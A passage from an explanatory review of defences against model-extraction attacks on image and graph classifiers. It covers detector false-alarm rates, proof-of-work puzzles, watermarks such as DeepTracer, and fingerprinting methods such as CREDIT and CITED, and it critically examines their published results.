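Jacobian augmentation, which moves queries to where the copy's output changes, costs about the same as honest use. Unrelated photographs cost up to twice as much, although nobody chose them for being near a boundary. The votes therefore seem to split mainly over unfamiliar images, which an honest customer can also have. The honest user in these experiments was the easiest kind to recognise, because they sent random images from the target's own test set.

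### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is copying the model, and a detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. Among 10,000 users, it flags about 100 honest ones and, on average, 0.95 attackers, so about 1 alarm in 106 is correct.

Even if a detector caught every attacker, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 honest user in 10,500 for half its alarms to be right. Published tests are far too small to demonstrate a rate that low. PRADA raised no false alarms on MNIST at the threshold of 0.96, but the test had only 15 simulated users. In a test of that size, a detector that wrongly flags 18% of honest users would still have a 5% chance of flagging none.

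A provider who closes accounts after a single alarm would therefore lose many honest customers for each attacker it removes. A manual review or a short delay does less harm when the alarm is wrong.

### Making suspicious queries expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues delay each answer until the user's computer has solved a puzzle. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the completed string, a scrambled number calculated from it, start with $k$ zeros in binary. Trial and error takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

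The server adds up the privacy cost of all the user's queries and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. It then sets $k$ so that the solving time grows exponentially with the difference. It has to store only one number per user. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Queries | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
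| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest user's | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Jacobian augmentation | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 30.5% |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 photographs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| DFME | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The most accurate copy also took some of the least work to make, because the MixMatch attacker had images just like the honest user's. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such images may be hard to collect. The defence therefore works against attackers who lack good data, who would need the most queries even without it.

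It also penalises honest users whose images are unfamiliar, though they still get correct answers. The Knockoff queries cost only 18% more than the honest user's, yet the wait rose from three minutes to more than six hours.

For DFME, the puzzles add about 730 hours of computing. If the published times are for one processor and an hour on it costs 5 cents, this adds about $37. By comparison, 20 million queries would cost $10,000 at $0.50 per 1,000. Charging more for the queries that get harder puzzles would discourage a well-funded attacker more than the puzzles do, but honest customers with unusual images would also pay more.

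### Watermarks

If an attack succeeds, the owner may want to show that a rival's model is a copy. A watermark is behaviour that the owner plants in the model before offering it, such as a wrong label for a certain kind of unusual image, hoping that copies will inherit it. A fingerprint is a property the model already has, which the owner measures and looks for in other models. Neither method prevents copying, and both are useless if the attacker keeps the copy private.

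The main difficulty with watermarks is that an attacker may never query the model with the odd images, so the copy may not learn their planted labels. Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot's entangled watermarks address this by training the model to use the same internal features for the odd images and ordinary ones. A copy that learns the ordinary task should then learn the watermark too.

In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build the odd images from the task's own training data. They choose four classes that represent the range of that data, shrink one image from each, and combine the four into one picture. The planted label is the class to which a model without the watermark assigns the lowest probability. An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's outputs for these pictures towards its outputs for real images of the planted class.

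The owner then makes a trial copy and keeps only pictures that get the planted label from both the marked model and the trial copy, but not from an unmarked model. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it up to 2,000 of these pictures. If more than 20% come back with the planted label, the owner concludes that the model is a copy. The test needs only hard labels, so the owner can run it through an ordinary public prediction service.

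The table shows how often copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the planted label.

| Attack | Entangled watermarks | DeepTracer | Accuracy of the copy with DeepTracer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian augmentation, soft labels | 79.75% | 82.05% | 66.32% |
| Jacobian augmentation, hard labels | 71.18% | 77.10% | 57.98% |
| Knockoff Nets, soft labels | 13.02% | 98.75% | 75.87% |
| Knockoff Nets, hard labels | 4.67% | 74.70% | 67.01% |
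| DFME, soft labels | 0.98% | 100.00% | 25.85% |
| DFME, hard labels | 34.72% | 97.15% | 16.69% |

DeepTracer does much better against Knockoff Nets. The DFME rows provide little evidence, because those copies were hardly better than guessing and may have assigned almost every input one of a few labels. The figures for entangled watermarks are odd because the original model gave the planted label only 19.44% of the time, far less often than the copies made with Jacobian augmentation. Something may have gone wrong when Yang and colleagues trained it. Entangled watermarks also lowered the original's accuracy by 4.14 points, while DeepTracer's model was slightly more accurate than one without a watermark.

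Yang and colleagues report that unmarked models gave DeepTracer's planted label to 0.07% of the test pictures before a selection step and 0% after it. The selection removes every picture that fools an unmarked model, so a zero for that same model is guaranteed. Both figures are also shares of pictures, whereas the risk of falsely accusing a developer depends on the share of independent models that exceed the 20% threshold. Yang and colleagues say they set the threshold after testing numerous models, but they don't give that share.

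A match also doesn't show who did the copying. When Yang and colleagues copied a copy, the second copy still gave the planted label between 89.3% and 100% of the time. If someone trained a model on a service's answers without knowing the service was a copy, their model would match too.

### Fingerprints and certificates

Dataset inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's private training data. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, it checks for knowledge that could only have come from those data, and the owner needs at least partial access to the suspect model. A positive result is evidence of a link to the data, but that evidence is weaker if the data were never fully private. A competitor's model trained on the same public images might show the same traces even if the competitor never queried the owner's model.

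Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, aim for a mathematical guarantee. They compare embeddings, the lists of features that a network computes just before its final scores. The owner adds random noise to the served model's embeddings and later estimates the mutual information between them and the suspect's embeddings on a set of verification inputs. If the estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy. The noise guarantees that the true mutual information is at most

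$$\beta = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,n$$

for $n$ inputs, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Delta$ the largest difference that changing one input can make to the embedding. The threshold lies between 0 and $\beta$. The certificate then limits the risk of a wrong verdict. For a copy whose true mutual information with the served model is $I$, the probability of missing it is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2|\mathcal{V}|\,(I - \tau)^2}{C^2}\right)$$

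where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of verification inputs and $C$ limits how much one of them can change the estimate. The bound on false accusations also shrinks exponentially as the owner adds inputs.

These bounds cover errors in the estimate, but they don't prove that independent models lie below the threshold and copies above it. If a rival's model had learned very similar features from similar data, its true mutual information could be above $\tau$, and more verification inputs would make a false accusation more certain.

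On CIFAR-10, CREDIT separated copies from independent models perfectly for four network designs, with an AUC of 100. The AUC is the percentage of pairs of one copy and one independent model in which the copy scores higher, so guessing gives 50. Entangled watermarks scored between 49 and 63. All the imperfect scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/162, as they would be with 81 pairs, such as those from nine copies and nine independent models. That is too few models to show that false accusations are rare. The copies came from distillation and Knockoff Nets, so the result doesn't cover data-free attacks either.

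The noise lowered a residual network's accuracy from 95.70% to 94.67%. The owner also needs the suspect's embeddings, which is a greater practical obstacle because a service that returns only labels or probabilities doesn't provide them. To get them, the owner would need the rival's cooperation or perhaps a court order.

### A signature from the boundary

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fingerprint-like test for copies of graph neural networks, which classify items connected in a network, such as papers that cite one another. The owner selects items near the target model's decision boundary and stores them with the target's answers as a signature. If a suspect model's answers match the signature closely enough, the owner treats it as a copy. The test works with either labels or embeddings and doesn't change the served model.

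To find these items, CITED gives each item $v$ a score and keeps those with the lowest:

$$s(v) = \max(0,\, z_q - z_p) - \lambda H(v)$$

$z_p$ is the highest logit, $z_q$ is the second-highest, $H(v)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term is meant to measure the gap between the top two classes, but as printed the term is always zero because $z_q$ is never larger than $z_p$. The score then depends on entropy alone, which isn't the same as closeness to the boundary. An item with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has higher entropy than one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although only the second lies on the boundary.

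A match is evidence of copying only if independent models usually answer differently on these items. An unrelated model that picks between two plausible classes will match the target about half the time by chance, so the owner has to measure how often independent models match before choosing a threshold.

CITED could also miss real copies. Shen and colleagues expect copies to inherit the signature because attackers tend to query near the boundary, but that assumption, which many detectors also rely on, is doubtful. A copy trained on ordinary inputs may be least faithful near the boundary, like the copy in the plane with the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 3.2$, and could then fail to match the signature.
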